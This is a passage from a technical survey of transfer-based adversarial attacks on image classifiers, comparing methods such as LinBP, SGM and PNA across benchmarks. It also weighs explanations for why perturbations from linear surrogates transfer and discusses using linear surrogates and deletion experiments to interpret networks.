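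| Method and surrogate | I-FGSM alone | With the method | Stronger attack alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGM, ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 27.4 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| DRA, ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 51.5 | 64.3 | 48.9 |
| LinBP, VGG-19 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| LinBP, EfficientNetV2 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 47.0 | 9.9 |
| LinBP, ConvNeXt | 11.7 | 11.0 | 66.4 | 81.2 |

DRA, which leads the model-related attacks in the 2026 benchmark, quadruples the success of I-FGSM but makes the stronger attack worse. LinBP's gain on VGG-19 disappears with the stronger attack. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, LinBP doesn't help I-FGSM but adds 15 points to the stronger attack. Testing with only one base attack can therefore hide a real gain or exaggerate one. ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 both use smooth activations instead of ReLUs, so smooth activations alone don't determine whether LinBP works.

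A tester can also inflate a result by picking the settings that work best on the final victims. Li and colleagues tuned each method on 500 separate images and also tested it on 15 victims they had not used for tuning.

### The victims' architectures

Testing LinBP only on convolutional networks would make it look far more general than it is. In the 2026 benchmark, it raised average success by 23 percentage points on the three convolutional victims, 8 on the four transformers and 2 on the five defences. The gain was largest on VGG-16, where success rose from 57.9% to 87.7%. On ViT, success rose only from 14.5% to 18.9%, and on PiT it hardly changed. Success on Visformer rose by 18 points, more than on the other transformers, perhaps because Visformer also contains convolutional layers.

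Two attacks can have the same average success rate but work better on different models. SGM, the skip gradient method, averaged 46.5% in the benchmark, almost the same as LinBP. But LinBP did better on VGG-16 (87.7% against 73.2%), and SGM did better on PiT (33.5% against 22.7%). Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with PGD as the base attack. When the attacks were crafted on ResNet-50, LinBP fooled VGG-16 91.5% of the time and a ViT 9.5% of the time, while SGM fooled them 85.4% and 13.4% of the time.

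An average also doesn't show how many images fool every model. In tests by Yu and colleagues, images made with LinBP fooled an average of 8.3 of 18 models, including the surrogate, but only 0.52% of the images fooled all 18.

### Defended victims

An average over defences can also mislead, because results vary so much between them. BPA raised success over MI-FGSM by 58 points on HGD, but by only 3 on the adversarially trained model and 6 on randomised smoothing. HGD alone accounts for more than half of BPA's average gain on the five defences.

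Testing a defence only with undefended surrogates can make it look stronger than it is, because an attacker who expects a defended victim can compute the attack on a defended surrogate. Most benchmarks leave out defended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues found that VNI-FGSM raised the average error of 66 defended models by 3.4 points when computed on undefended surrogates and by 17.2 points when computed on one defended surrogate. On ImageNet, the increases were 1.7 and 8.1 points.

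However, a defended surrogate is a poor choice against undefended victims. On CIFAR-10, switching to a defended surrogate cut VNI-FGSM's effect on undefended victims from 80 points to 24. Sharing an architecture doesn't make up for a mismatch in defenses. At ε = 4/255, the seven attacks that Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 each fooled a robustly trained ResNet-50 at most 2.2% of the time.

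### Untargeted and targeted goals

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so its success rate can include ordinary mistakes and errors caused by general damage to the image. Such errors rarely produce one particular label out of a thousand, so targeted success is better evidence that an attack has found something the models share.

Attacks with similar success rates when any wrong label will do can differ widely when they must produce a chosen label. In the 2026 benchmark's untargeted tests, BFA, which disrupts a network's internal features, averaged 71.6%, and L2T, which learns how to transform the image during the attack, averaged 76.4%. In the targeted tests, which used 300 steps instead of ten, BFA averaged 4.3% and L2T 56.6%.

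A targeted test can also be too strict to be useful for comparing methods. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks at ε = 4/255. Six never produced the chosen label on another model, and the seventh, OPS, did so 0.3% of the time on average. The researchers recommend ε = 16/255 for targeted tests.

### What goes into the average

Wang and colleagues include ResNet-50 in their averages, although it is the surrogate, so attacks on it are white-box. Leaving it out lowers the average for MI-FGSM from 38.3% to 33.1% and for LinBP from 46.6% to 42.1%.

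Including the surrogate in the average can also distort a comparison between attacks. FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM but does much worse on the surrogate, ResNet-50, so their published averages are close, at 30.3% and 27.7%. Without ResNet-50, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, a gap of seven percentage points.

### Why the 2020 and 2026 figures differ

At ε = 16/255, Guo and colleagues report an average success rate of 89.75% for LinBP from ResNet-50, nearly twice the 46.6% in the 2026 benchmark. They attacked five undefended convolutional networks, while the 2026 average includes four transformers and five defences.

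Results differ even for the same type of victim. LinBP fooled Inception v3 83.66% of the time in Guo and colleagues' 2020 tests and 47.5% in Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests. Guo and colleagues excluded images that a victim already got wrong, which should have lowered their figure, so the choice of images can't explain the gap. They used PGD where Wang and colleagues used MI-FGSM, and they normally ran 300 steps on ImageNet instead of ten. The longer run seems the most likely cause, because LinBP gains so much from extra steps, but the models' weights may also differ. Wang and colleagues note that newer weights for the ResNet family, from the widely used torchvision library, are more robust, and recommend them. Most of the 2020 results also use different budgets from the 2026 results.

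Results in recent papers can differ by nearly as much. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255, OPS fooled a ViT 90.6% of the time in the 2026 benchmark and 65.0% in tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who used the same collection of attack code. They counted only images that all their models had classified correctly, but that explains at most part of the difference. A new method should therefore be compared with a baseline from the same run rather than with a number from an earlier paper.

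### Transformers as surrogates

Attacks from transformers to convolutional networks tend to transfer better than attacks in the other direction. Li and colleagues, using SGM and their stronger base attack, found that images made on a ViT fooled five convolutional victims 63% to 72% of the time, while images made on ResNet-50 fooled four transformers 52% to 63% of the time. ResNet-50 was still the better surrogate against older convolutional networks. Images made on it fooled VGG-19 97% of the time, compared with 72% for the ViT. A tester who used only older convolutional victims would wrongly conclude that ResNet-50 is the better surrogate in general.

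LinBP's idea of simplifying the backward pass has a counterpart in transformers. An attention head returns AV, where V is a linear function of the patch features and A holds the weights with which each patch draws on the others. Since A also depends on the features, a small change to them alters the output by

A·dV + dA·V.

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced Pay No Attention (PNA), an attack that drops the second term by treating A as a constant in the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same. The reasoning is that each model sets its attention weights in its own way, so a perturbation that exploits this is less likely to work on other models.

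PNA makes the attention step linear in V, but the linear map varies between images because PNA keeps the attention weights computed for the current image and ignores only how they would change. LinBP instead replaces the ReLU masks with fixed slopes. PNA also keeps the usual gradients for the transformer's other nonlinear parts.

Yu and colleagues tested PNA on a ViT with ε = 16/255. Adding it to PGD raised success from 10.2% to 16.7% on ResNet-50, from 29.5% to 38.4% on DeiT-B, a similar transformer, and from 14.0% to 16.2% on Swin. Adding it to MI-FGSM lowered success on Swin from 18.7% to 18.3%, although they conclude that PNA improves transfer to every model.

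The base attack makes a large difference, as it does with LinBP on ConvNeXt. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, Li and colleagues found that PNA raised I-FGSM's average success rate from 9.7% to 12.9% and their stronger attack's from 63.4% to 80.2%.

The 2026 benchmark tests PNA combined with PatchOut, which perturbs only a random selection of patches at each step. The average is 53.6% with the ViT surrogate included and 50.1% without it. The benchmark doesn't measure how much skipping the attention gradient helps, because it has no MI-FGSM result computed on the same ViT.

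### Checklist for a claimed improvement

- Find the victims' error rate on the same images without an attack, and with random noise of the same size.
- Recalculate the average without the surrogate.
- Check that the baseline had the same budget, steps and number of backward passes.
- Look for a gain on top of a strong base attack as well as I-FGSM.
- Read the results for convolutional networks, transformers and each defence separately.
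- For defended victims, look for a test with a defended surrogate.
- Look for results at ε = 4/255 or with a chosen target label.
- Disregard comparisons with success rates copied from another paper.

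## Why perturbations from linear surrogates transfer

Making a surrogate more linear often makes its perturbations transfer better, especially when the attack takes many steps. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that trained networks all resemble a common linear classifier, which could explain this gain. Guo and colleagues removed ReLUs from VGG-19 and called the hypothesis "partially verified" by the results. But removing ReLUs changes more than a surrogate's linearity, and several other explanations of transfer predict the same gain.

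### A strong and a weak form of the hypothesis

According to the strong form of the linearity hypothesis, networks trained for the same task share one underlying linear model, and each adds its own nonlinear details. If so, perturbations computed on a linear classifier trained on the same data should fool deep networks about as often as those computed on a deep surrogate. The closest linear fits to different networks should also have similar coefficients, and perturbations computed on different networks for the same image should point in roughly the same direction.

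The weak form concerns only the surrogate. An attack that follows a network's curvature exploits details found only in that network, so a more linear surrogate gives attack directions less specific to it. The victims need not be linear or share a linear model. If so, more linearity should help as long as nothing else about the surrogate gets worse, and it should help most over many steps. LinBP fits this, since nearly all of its gain on ImageNet came from taking many steps.

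The strong form ties the shared direction to a linear classifier trained on one task's labels, so it doesn't account for transfer between models that perform different tasks, such as semantic segmentation and object detection. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also lists this kind of transfer.

### Logistic regression as the surrogate

Papernot and colleagues' attacks on Amazon's and Google's classifiers, which used a logistic regression as the surrogate, are weaker evidence for the strong form than they look. Amazon's documentation showed that its classifier was also a logistic regression, so the 96% success rate against it measures transfer from one linear model to another. Google had not disclosed its model type, but its accuracy on MNIST was 92%, almost the same as Amazon's, and Papernot and colleagues suspected that it was shallow too.

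They trained five logistic regressions on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits, and more than 94% of the adversarial examples made on one fooled each of the others. For deep networks trained on the same five sets, the rate was at least 49%. This supports one part of the conjecture, that linear classifiers learn nearly the same weights from different samples of the data.

Papernot and colleagues then compared different kinds of model, using perturbations of similar size. Examples made on a logistic regression fooled a support vector machine (another linear classifier) 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. They fooled every victim except the deep network more often than examples made on a deep network did. They fooled the deep network less often, and no source's examples fooled it even 40% of the time. The strong form predicts a higher rate. Examples made on Szegedy and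 colleagues' most regularised linear classifier fooled two networks nearly half the time, but those networks were fully connected, whereas Papernot and colleagues' network was convolutional.

Linear surrogates may be appealing partly because they need little data. After 800 queries to Google's classifier, perturbations from the logistic regression fooled it 88.94% of the time, against 84.50% for those from a deep network. After 6,400 queries, the deep network did better, at 97.17% against 92.05%.

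### A direction that works on every linear classifier

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that linear victims share an adversarial direction when a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly. Let w* be the weight vector, scaled to length 1, of the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and let γ* be its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest data point.

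A standard result on this classifier writes w* as a weighted sum of the data points, w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, no αᵢ is negative, and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Now take any other separating classifier, with weights w of length 1, bias b and margin γ. Because Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, adding b inside the sum changes nothing:

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ = γ/γ*.

The right-hand side is positive, so a step against w* lowers the score of every separating classifier. A large enough step therefore makes any such classifier misclassify any positive point, and a large enough step along w* makes it misclassify any negative point.

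The guarantee implies little about small perturbations. For the point nearest to a classifier's boundary, a step slightly longer than γ* is enough. For other points, the required step has no upper limit, because a classifier can separate the data while being almost perpendicular to w*.

Charles and colleagues extend the result to classifiers that make some mistakes and are trained on independent samples. If the samples are large and each classifier is confidently right on most of its own training set, then with high probability a single direction is adversarial for both classifiers on most of the points in the two training sets.

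They also prove that a shared direction exists for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, but only for one of the two classes and only if the output weights are all non-negative. That direction also works on linear classifiers, but w* is not guaranteed to work on the ReLU networks. From this they infer that perturbations from more complex models are more likely to transfer, which is nearly the opposite of the weak form. The MNIST comparison supports their inference only in part, because the deep network's perturbations transferred better to a deep victim, but logistic regression's transferred better to all the others. The surrogate's resemblance to the victim explains these results better than its complexity does.

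### How much of an attack different models share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the overlap directly. For each MNIST digit, they looked for the largest set of mutually perpendicular perturbations that all fool the same network. If the loss is linear with gradient g, a perturbation of a given length works when its cosine with g is large enough. The squared cosines between g and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can have a cosine of α or more. If an attacker can perturb the input by five times the length needed along g, they can therefore use 25 perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.2.

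On a fully connected network, the method found an average of 44.28 such directions per digit, of which 24.87 also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18. The directions are all partly aligned with the same gradient, and a larger budget would produce more of them, so they should not be counted as separate weaknesses. Transfer was much weaker between two convolutional networks, where the method found 15.18 directions on the source and only 2.24 transferred.

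One of their side experiments supports the weak form. They searched for perturbations inside the single linear region around each digit. They found one for 93% of the digits, but these transferred only 17% of the time, compared with 94% for steps along the gradient. To stay inside the region, a perturbation must leave every ReLU in its current state, and those constraints differ between networks.

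Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. Along the adversarial direction for one neural network, that network's boundary was 1.64 from the digit on average, and a second network's boundary lay within 0.32 of the first. Logistic regression's boundary was also close to those of the other models, even in the direction of the nearest digit from another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either boundary, so a perturbation that slightly overshoots one boundary will usually cross the other. The gaps were much larger, however, along directions computed on a support vector machine.

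### A perturbation computed without a model

Tramèr and colleagues came closest to testing the strong form directly, though they used no surrogate. They shifted every 3 in MNIST by the same vector, of length 4 and pointing from the average 3 to the average 7, and shifted every 7 by the opposite vector. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original digits | Shifted digits |
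|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 |

The fully connected network is almost as vulnerable as the linear model. Random noise is unlikely to have this effect, since even larger noise barely affected Szegedy and colleagues' networks. The effect also appeared in malware detection, where changing fewer than ten of 1,000 yes-or-no features cut a linear model's accuracy from over 94% to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

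A shared linear direction therefore exists in these tasks, but it accounts for much less of the convolutional network's weakness. A theorem by Tramèr and colleagues, which treats a network as a feature map followed by a linear layer, suggests why. The shift is guaranteed to fool the network on some inputs if it moves the features mainly along the line between the two class averages in feature space and the last layer's weights are also aligned with that line. The first condition failed for the convolutional network. All of these classifiers are small, and the results don't show how much of the direction remains in a large photograph classifier.

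### When linear and quadratic models don't share perturbations

Tramèr and colleagues also built a dataset on which transfer fails. On unaltered images of 3s and 7s, linear and quadratic models each reached over 98% accuracy, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3.

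The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A linear model can't use a product, so it still relies on the strokes, while the quadratic model learns to rely on the product. Both models remain easy to fool, the linear one with the usual gradient attack and the quadratic one by flipping the signs of the central pixels. Neither perturbation transfers, so an attacker has to combine them to fool both models.

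Even if two models are both accurate and easy to fool, they therefore share adversarial examples only if they rely on the same properties of the data. The strong form assumes that ordinary images lead all networks to rely on properties that a linear model can use.

*PubDef* (2023) tested whether perturbations from many sources line up for the same image, as the strong form predicts. It applied principal component analysis to 264 adversarial versions of a CIFAR-10 image to see whether a few directions account for most of the variation. It found some evidence of alignment for perturbations made on robustly trained models, but tested only three images.

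### Lost gradient information

If the explanation behind the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) is right, linearity helps only because it preserves gradient information that ReLUs and max-pooling would discard. A comparison of BPA with LinBP on ResNet-50 by Wang, Tong and He supports this explanation. They combined each method with five base attacks and tested every combination on nine victims. BPA did better than LinBP in all 45 comparisons, although its average lead was only about two points with SSA, an attack that varies the image's frequency content.

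The most linear backward pass is thus not the best one. But most of BPA's lead came from its softmax rule, which moves max-pooling towards average pooling. Average pooling is linear, so either explanation could account for that gain. Neither explains why fully restoring the max-pooling gradient, which makes that layer's backward pass linear, reduced success on ordinary victims.

### Steadier and better-aligned gradients

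*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) explains transfer by the gradients of the two models, whether or not either is linear. Let g_s be the surrogate's gradient and g_v the victim's. A step of length ε along g_s changes the victim's loss by about

ε‖g_v‖·cos(g_s, g_v).

The attack therefore works best when the victim has large gradients and the surrogate's gradients align with them. A stable surrogate loss also helps, because an attack on a bumpy loss can stop at a poor local maximum. In the paper's illustration, an example computed on a simple surrogate fools both a simple and a complex victim.

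On this account, linearity and strong regularisation are two ways of getting a steady gradient. The account explains why logistic regression did badly against Papernot and colleagues' deep network, since even a perfectly steady gradient is little use if it is poorly aligned. It also fits the results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose classifiers were all linear but differed widely in how well they worked as surrogates. The most regularised one did best, though with larger perturbations.

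The weak form is hard to distinguish from this explanation because a surrogate with fewer activations usually has steadier gradients too. Their predictions differ for a nonlinear surrogate smoothed by regularisation. If steadiness and alignment are what matter, its perturbations should transfer as well as those from a linear surrogate.

### Fragile features and tilted boundaries

Two further explanations attribute transfer to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them fools all of these networks. In their best-known experiment, they perturbed training images until a network gave each a chosen wrong label, then trained a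 new network on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. The new network classified ordinary images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the classes in ordinary images.

A linear model can use some patterns of this kind, such as the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, but not others, such as the product of the two central pixels. The feature explanation covers both cases, while the strong form covers only the first. But the feature explanation doesn't predict which features two architectures will share, so it can fit almost any transfer rate after the fact.

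Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that linearity alone does not make a classifier easy to fool. Its vulnerability depends on the angle at which its boundary passes the data. Suppose two classes lie at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, and x₂ is always zero. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ classify this data identically. The first can be fooled only by moving x₁ past zero, but the second has a tilted boundary, so changing x₂ by slightly more than 0.1 can fool it.

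If nothing in the data determines the tilt, two models will tilt differently and their perturbations won't transfer. Regularisation removes much of the arbitrary tilt and leaves weights closer to the difference between the class averages, which models share. That would explain why the most regularised linear surrogate transferred best. Tilting is a weaker explanation for why deleting ReLUs from a network's late layers should help transfer.

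### Interactions between parts of the perturbation

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* proposes that perturbations transfer when their parts work independently. It divides a perturbation δ into regions and defines the interaction between two regions as the loss they cause together beyond what they cause separately. For small perturbations, the interactions add up to δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the surrogate's loss. This sum measures how much the loss curves along the perturbation and would be zero if the loss were linear, so this explanation is close to the weak form.

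The evidence comes from 50 ImageNet images and four networks, two ResNets and two DenseNets. Among perturbations of equal length, those with weaker interactions on the source network raised the victim network's error margin more, and the correlation was strong. Penalizing interactions during the attack also improved transfer.

The proposed reason is that strong interactions come from an attack aimed at one wrong class. If the surrogate ranks dog second for a picture of a cat, the attack pushes towards dog, which may not help against a victim that ranks horse second. This explanation depends on networks usually disagreeing about which class ranks second. But Goodfellow and colleagues made their conjecture after observing that different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label, which seems to conflict with that assumption.

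The proof that LinBP reduces interactions relies on strong simplifications. It covers two classes and infinitely many tiny steps, and it omits the sign and clipping operations that real attacks use. It also assumes that the perturbation barely changes which ReLUs are active, although LinBP is meant to account for ReLUs that might switch.

With the ReLUs fixed, the proof shows even less than it seems to. The network's score is then linear, w·x + b, and the interactions add up to p(1 − p)(w·δ)², where p is the predicted probability of the true class. An ordinary gradient attack moves the input along w, which gives the largest total for a perturbation of that length. LinBP has a smaller total because it moves the input in another direction, and random noise would have a smaller total still. Since random noise barely transfers, weak interactions can't be sufficient for transfer.

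### Adversarially trained surrogates

Some of these explanations make different predictions about adversarially trained networks. An attack's path crosses fewer linear regions in such a network, so the weak form predicts that the network will be a better surrogate against every kind of victim. Adversarial training also stops the network from relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. The feature explanation therefore predicts that attacks built on it will transfer well to other robust networks and poorly to ordinary ones.

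Two studies from late 2025 seem to disagree about whether robust surrogates produce more transferable adversarial examples. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports that they do, while Fenaux and colleagues report that a surrogate's robustness does not correlate with transfer.

The two claims are about different comparisons. Awad and colleagues took four small architectures, trained each once normally and once adversarially, and asked whether adversarial training helped. Fenaux and colleagues asked whether more robustness helps among defended surrogates. They ranked defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, drew one from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten to attack the other defended models. The correlations for their nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could reflect chance or a real relationship, so the test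 rules out only a very strong link.

The main disagreement is about ordinary victims. The next table gives the victims' error rates on ImageNet, in per cent. The figures from Fenaux and colleagues are for the VNI-FGSM attack with the defended surrogate of median robustness. Without an attack, their ordinary victims had an error rate of 24.2% and their defended victims 28.3%.

| Surrogate | Victim | Awad, ε = 16/255 | Fenaux, ε = 4/255 |
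|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 67.1 | 58.2 |
| Defended | Ordinary | 73.4 | 34.8 |
| Ordinary | Defended | 51.9 | 30.0 |
| Defended | Defended | 86.8 | 36.4 |

Both studies find that defended surrogates are better against defended victims. Against ordinary victims, they are slightly better in one study and far worse in the other.

Several differences in design could explain this. Awad and colleagues trained their models against perturbations of at most 2/255, then attacked with a budget eight times as large. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from a public collection that ranks ImageNet models at 4/255, and attacked with that same budget. Training against small perturbations may smooth a network's gradients but leave most of its fragile features in place, so that perturbations computed from it still work on ordinary networks. Stronger training would remove more of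 those features. A large budget also lets an attack damage the coarser features that robust and ordinary networks share. The attacks differed too, since Awad and colleagues averaged gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, which may itself favour coarse features.

The feature explanation predicts the pattern in Fenaux and colleagues' results, and that pattern counts against the weak form as a complete account. Awad and colleagues also favour shared features as the explanation. Their direct evidence is a few attribution maps for example images, which can suggest this explanation but can't establish it. In these maps, a robust network responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary network responds to the texture of its feathers.

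LGV, which keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate before computing the perturbation, is an exception to this pattern. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it raised the error rate of ordinary victims to 95.48%, while the other eight attacks from the same surrogate reached at most 32.78%. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training undoes the surrogate's robustness, in which case the surrogate regained the features that ordinary victims rely on.

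### Experiments that separate the explanations

Guo and colleagues' removal experiment changed linearity and accuracy together. A cleaner experiment would train a series of surrogates with fewer and fewer activations to the same accuracy, then compare transfer. The penalty of Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff could produce such a series, because it removed most of a ResNet's activations on CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy by only about two points. LinBP holds accuracy fixed because it doesn't change the forward pass, so its gains on ResNet-50 show that differences in accuracy don't fully explain transfer. But LinBP also restores the masked gradient, so its gains could come from linearity or from recovering the information that masking removed.

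A fixed random mask could separate those two explanations. The tester would replace each ReLU mask in the backward pass with a random pattern of ones and zeros that has the usual number of zeros but is the same for every image. The tail's backward pass would then be linear but still discard as much of the gradient as before. Transfer should improve over ordinary backpropagation if linearity is what helps, but not if the zeros are what hurts. A random mask also ignores which units matter for the image, so a lack of improvement would be harder to interpret than an improvement.

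To separate the effect of steady gradients from that of linearity itself, a tester could regularise a nonlinear surrogate until its gradients match those of a partly linear surrogate in how little they vary from point to point and how well they align with the gradients of a set of spare models. If perturbations from the two surrogates then transferred equally well, linearity would add nothing beyond its effect on these two properties. None of the studies described here ran this comparison or the one with a fixed mask.

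To test the strong form directly, one could fit the closest linear model to each of several independently trained networks, compare the coefficients, and remove the component the linear models share from ordinary adversarial perturbations. If the networks' common linear model causes transfer, success should fall sharply on the victims and much less on the surrogate. Removing a random component of the same size instead would show how much of the fall comes from weakening the perturbation.

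## Using a linear surrogate to explain a network

The surrogate's coefficients give an attacker a direction in which to change the input, and they also describe what the network responds to. Each coefficient is the average rise in a class score when one pixel brightens. For MNIST, the coefficients form a matrix β with 784 rows, one per pixel, and ten columns, one per digit. Arranging a column as a 28 × 28 image gives a template for that class.

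### Templates and singular directions

In the template for 3, pixels with positive coefficients raise the surrogate's score for 3, and pixels with negative coefficients lower it. A single template is easy to overinterpret, because adding the same picture to every template would change how they look but shift all ten scores equally, leaving the softmax probabilities unchanged. The difference between two templates is better defined, because the shared picture cancels. The template for 3 minus the template for 7 gives the coefficients of the surrogate's log-odds between those two digits.

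Belrose and Rigg followed the template for the digit 3 through an unusually long training run. A recognisable 3 emerged from noise, and they found it clearest between steps 4,096 and 16,384, after which the network began to overfit. In their figure caption, however, they write that it was clearest when the linear fit's unexplained variance was lowest. In the run for which they plot that variance, the minimum came within roughly the first 500 steps, so the two statements agree only if the long run behaved differently.

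The singular value decomposition (SVD) looks at all ten templates together. It writes β as a sum of up to ten terms,

β = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each uᵢ is a unit vector in pixel space, which can be viewed as an image, and each vᵢ is a unit vector over the ten classes. Moving an image by one unit along uᵢ changes the surrogate's scores by σᵢvᵢ, so the singular values σᵢ rank the directions by how much they affect the scores. The uᵢ are mutually perpendicular, and any change to the image that is perpendicular to all of them does not affect the surrogate's scores.

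Suppose there are two pixels and two classes, with templates (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The first singular direction is pixel 1, with σ = 4.24, and increasing it raises one class's score and lowers the other's. The second is pixel 2, with σ = 1.41, and increasing it raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the classification. Subtracting the average template from each class's template before the SVD would remove such directions and leave at most nine for MNIST's ten classes.

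σᵢ measures the response to a step of fixed length, so a large σᵢ doesn't guarantee that the direction uᵢ matters for real images. If digits hardly vary along uᵢ, that direction has little effect on how the surrogate's output differs between them. Multiplying σᵢ by the standard deviation of the images along uᵢ gives a more useful ranking. Ranking by the variation alone would be worse. In a small network that had learned an easy and a hard feature, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) kept only the directions in which the network's internal representation varied most. Two directions were enough for the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four.

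### Deleting the surrogate's directions

A template can look convincing and still have little to do with how the network works. Belrose and Rigg therefore tested the singular directions by deleting them from the network's inputs. For the top k directions, they replaced each test image x with

P_k x = x − Σ uᵢ(uᵢ·x), for i from 1 to k.

With all ten dimensions deleted, the surrogate gives every image the same scores, so its accuracy must fall to about chance. The network's accuracy didn't have to fall too, but it dropped along with the surrogate's, to below 50% after four deletions and to nearly chance after ten, even though the other 774 dimensions were intact and people could still read the digits.

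Belrose and Rigg call this an adversarial attack, but unlike the attacks in the earlier sections, it applies the same projection to every image, doesn't use the label, and has no perturbation budget. Removing an image's component along the deleted directions may change some pixels by far more than a typical ε. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how robust the network is to small perturbations.

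Deleting the directions is more informative as a test of the explanation. The digits remain legible, so the rest of the image still holds information about the class. The network failed because it relied on the deleted directions and could not use what was left. Even linear information about the class probably survives, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and a classifier trained on the projected images could use the ones that remain. One could check this by training a new network on projected images and measuring its accuracy.

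The projection could exaggerate the damage in two ways. Besides removing differences between images, it removes part of the average image, which shifts every input by the same amount. It also produces pixel values that never occur in MNIST, such as grey or negative backgrounds. Removing only each image's deviation from the average image m along the directions uᵢ, with x − Σ uᵢ(uᵢ·(x − m)), would avoid the constant shift but could still produce these pixel values.

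The opposite experiment would keep the surrogate's ten directions and replace everything else with its average. If the network still classified well, the case for the surrogate would be much stronger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, draws a similar distinction between deleting information, which tests whether a behaviour needs it, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to test whether the information they carry is sufficient.

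### Random directions as a control

Deleting any ten directions might do some harm, so the obvious control is to delete ten random ones. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this control to test whether the language model BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's activations, deleted the classifier's directions, and repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer. For 12 parts of speech, they had to delete 264 directions.

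BERT's word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9% after this deletion, compared with 89.7% after deleting the same number of random directions. A classifier could also identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting the directions that encode them slightly improved BERT's word prediction. A property can therefore be easy to read from a network even if the network doesn't use it at that point.

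*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that make smaller edits. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE (introduced in *LEACE*, 2023) computes the smallest edit that removes all the class information a linear classifier could use. The table shows word-prediction accuracy in per cent after each deletion, next to the matching random control.

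| Property | Repeated classifiers | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With repeated classifiers, random deletion did more damage in two of the three cases. The number of deleted directions helps explain this. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the random control for grammatical relations deleted 779 directions, so nothing was left. When the methods deleted only 12 to 45 directions, random deletion had almost no effect.

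Removing ten random directions would probably have little effect on MNIST too. On average they account for 10/784, or 1.3%, of an image's squared length, while the surrogate's directions may account for much more. A fairer control would use random directions that remove as much of the variation between images as the surrogate's do.

### Features of the model or features of the data

Even a well-matched random control doesn't establish that the directions are features of the model itself, which is what Belrose and Rigg set out to find. Anyone with labelled digits can find directions that distinguish the classes without looking at a network, and deleting those directions might break the network just as thoroughly.

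The surrogate is a least-squares fit to the network's outputs. Fitting the labels in the same way gives an ordinary linear classifier, whose directions may be similar to the surrogate's if the network is accurate, since its outputs then largely follow the labels. Training may add to the resemblance, since *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that networks first learn roughly what a linear classifier would and retain it later. Belrose and Rigg's fit also uses the labels directly, because its input distribution has a separate mean and covariance for each digit.

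Experiments without a surrogate have produced similar effects. The shift between the average 3 and the average 7, described in the previous section, reduced a fully connected network's accuracy by more than half. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) used LEACE to give every class of images the same average. The images remained recognisable, but in every architecture tested, networks trained on them learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. So the fact that images stay legible after directions are deleted does not show that those directions came from a particular network.

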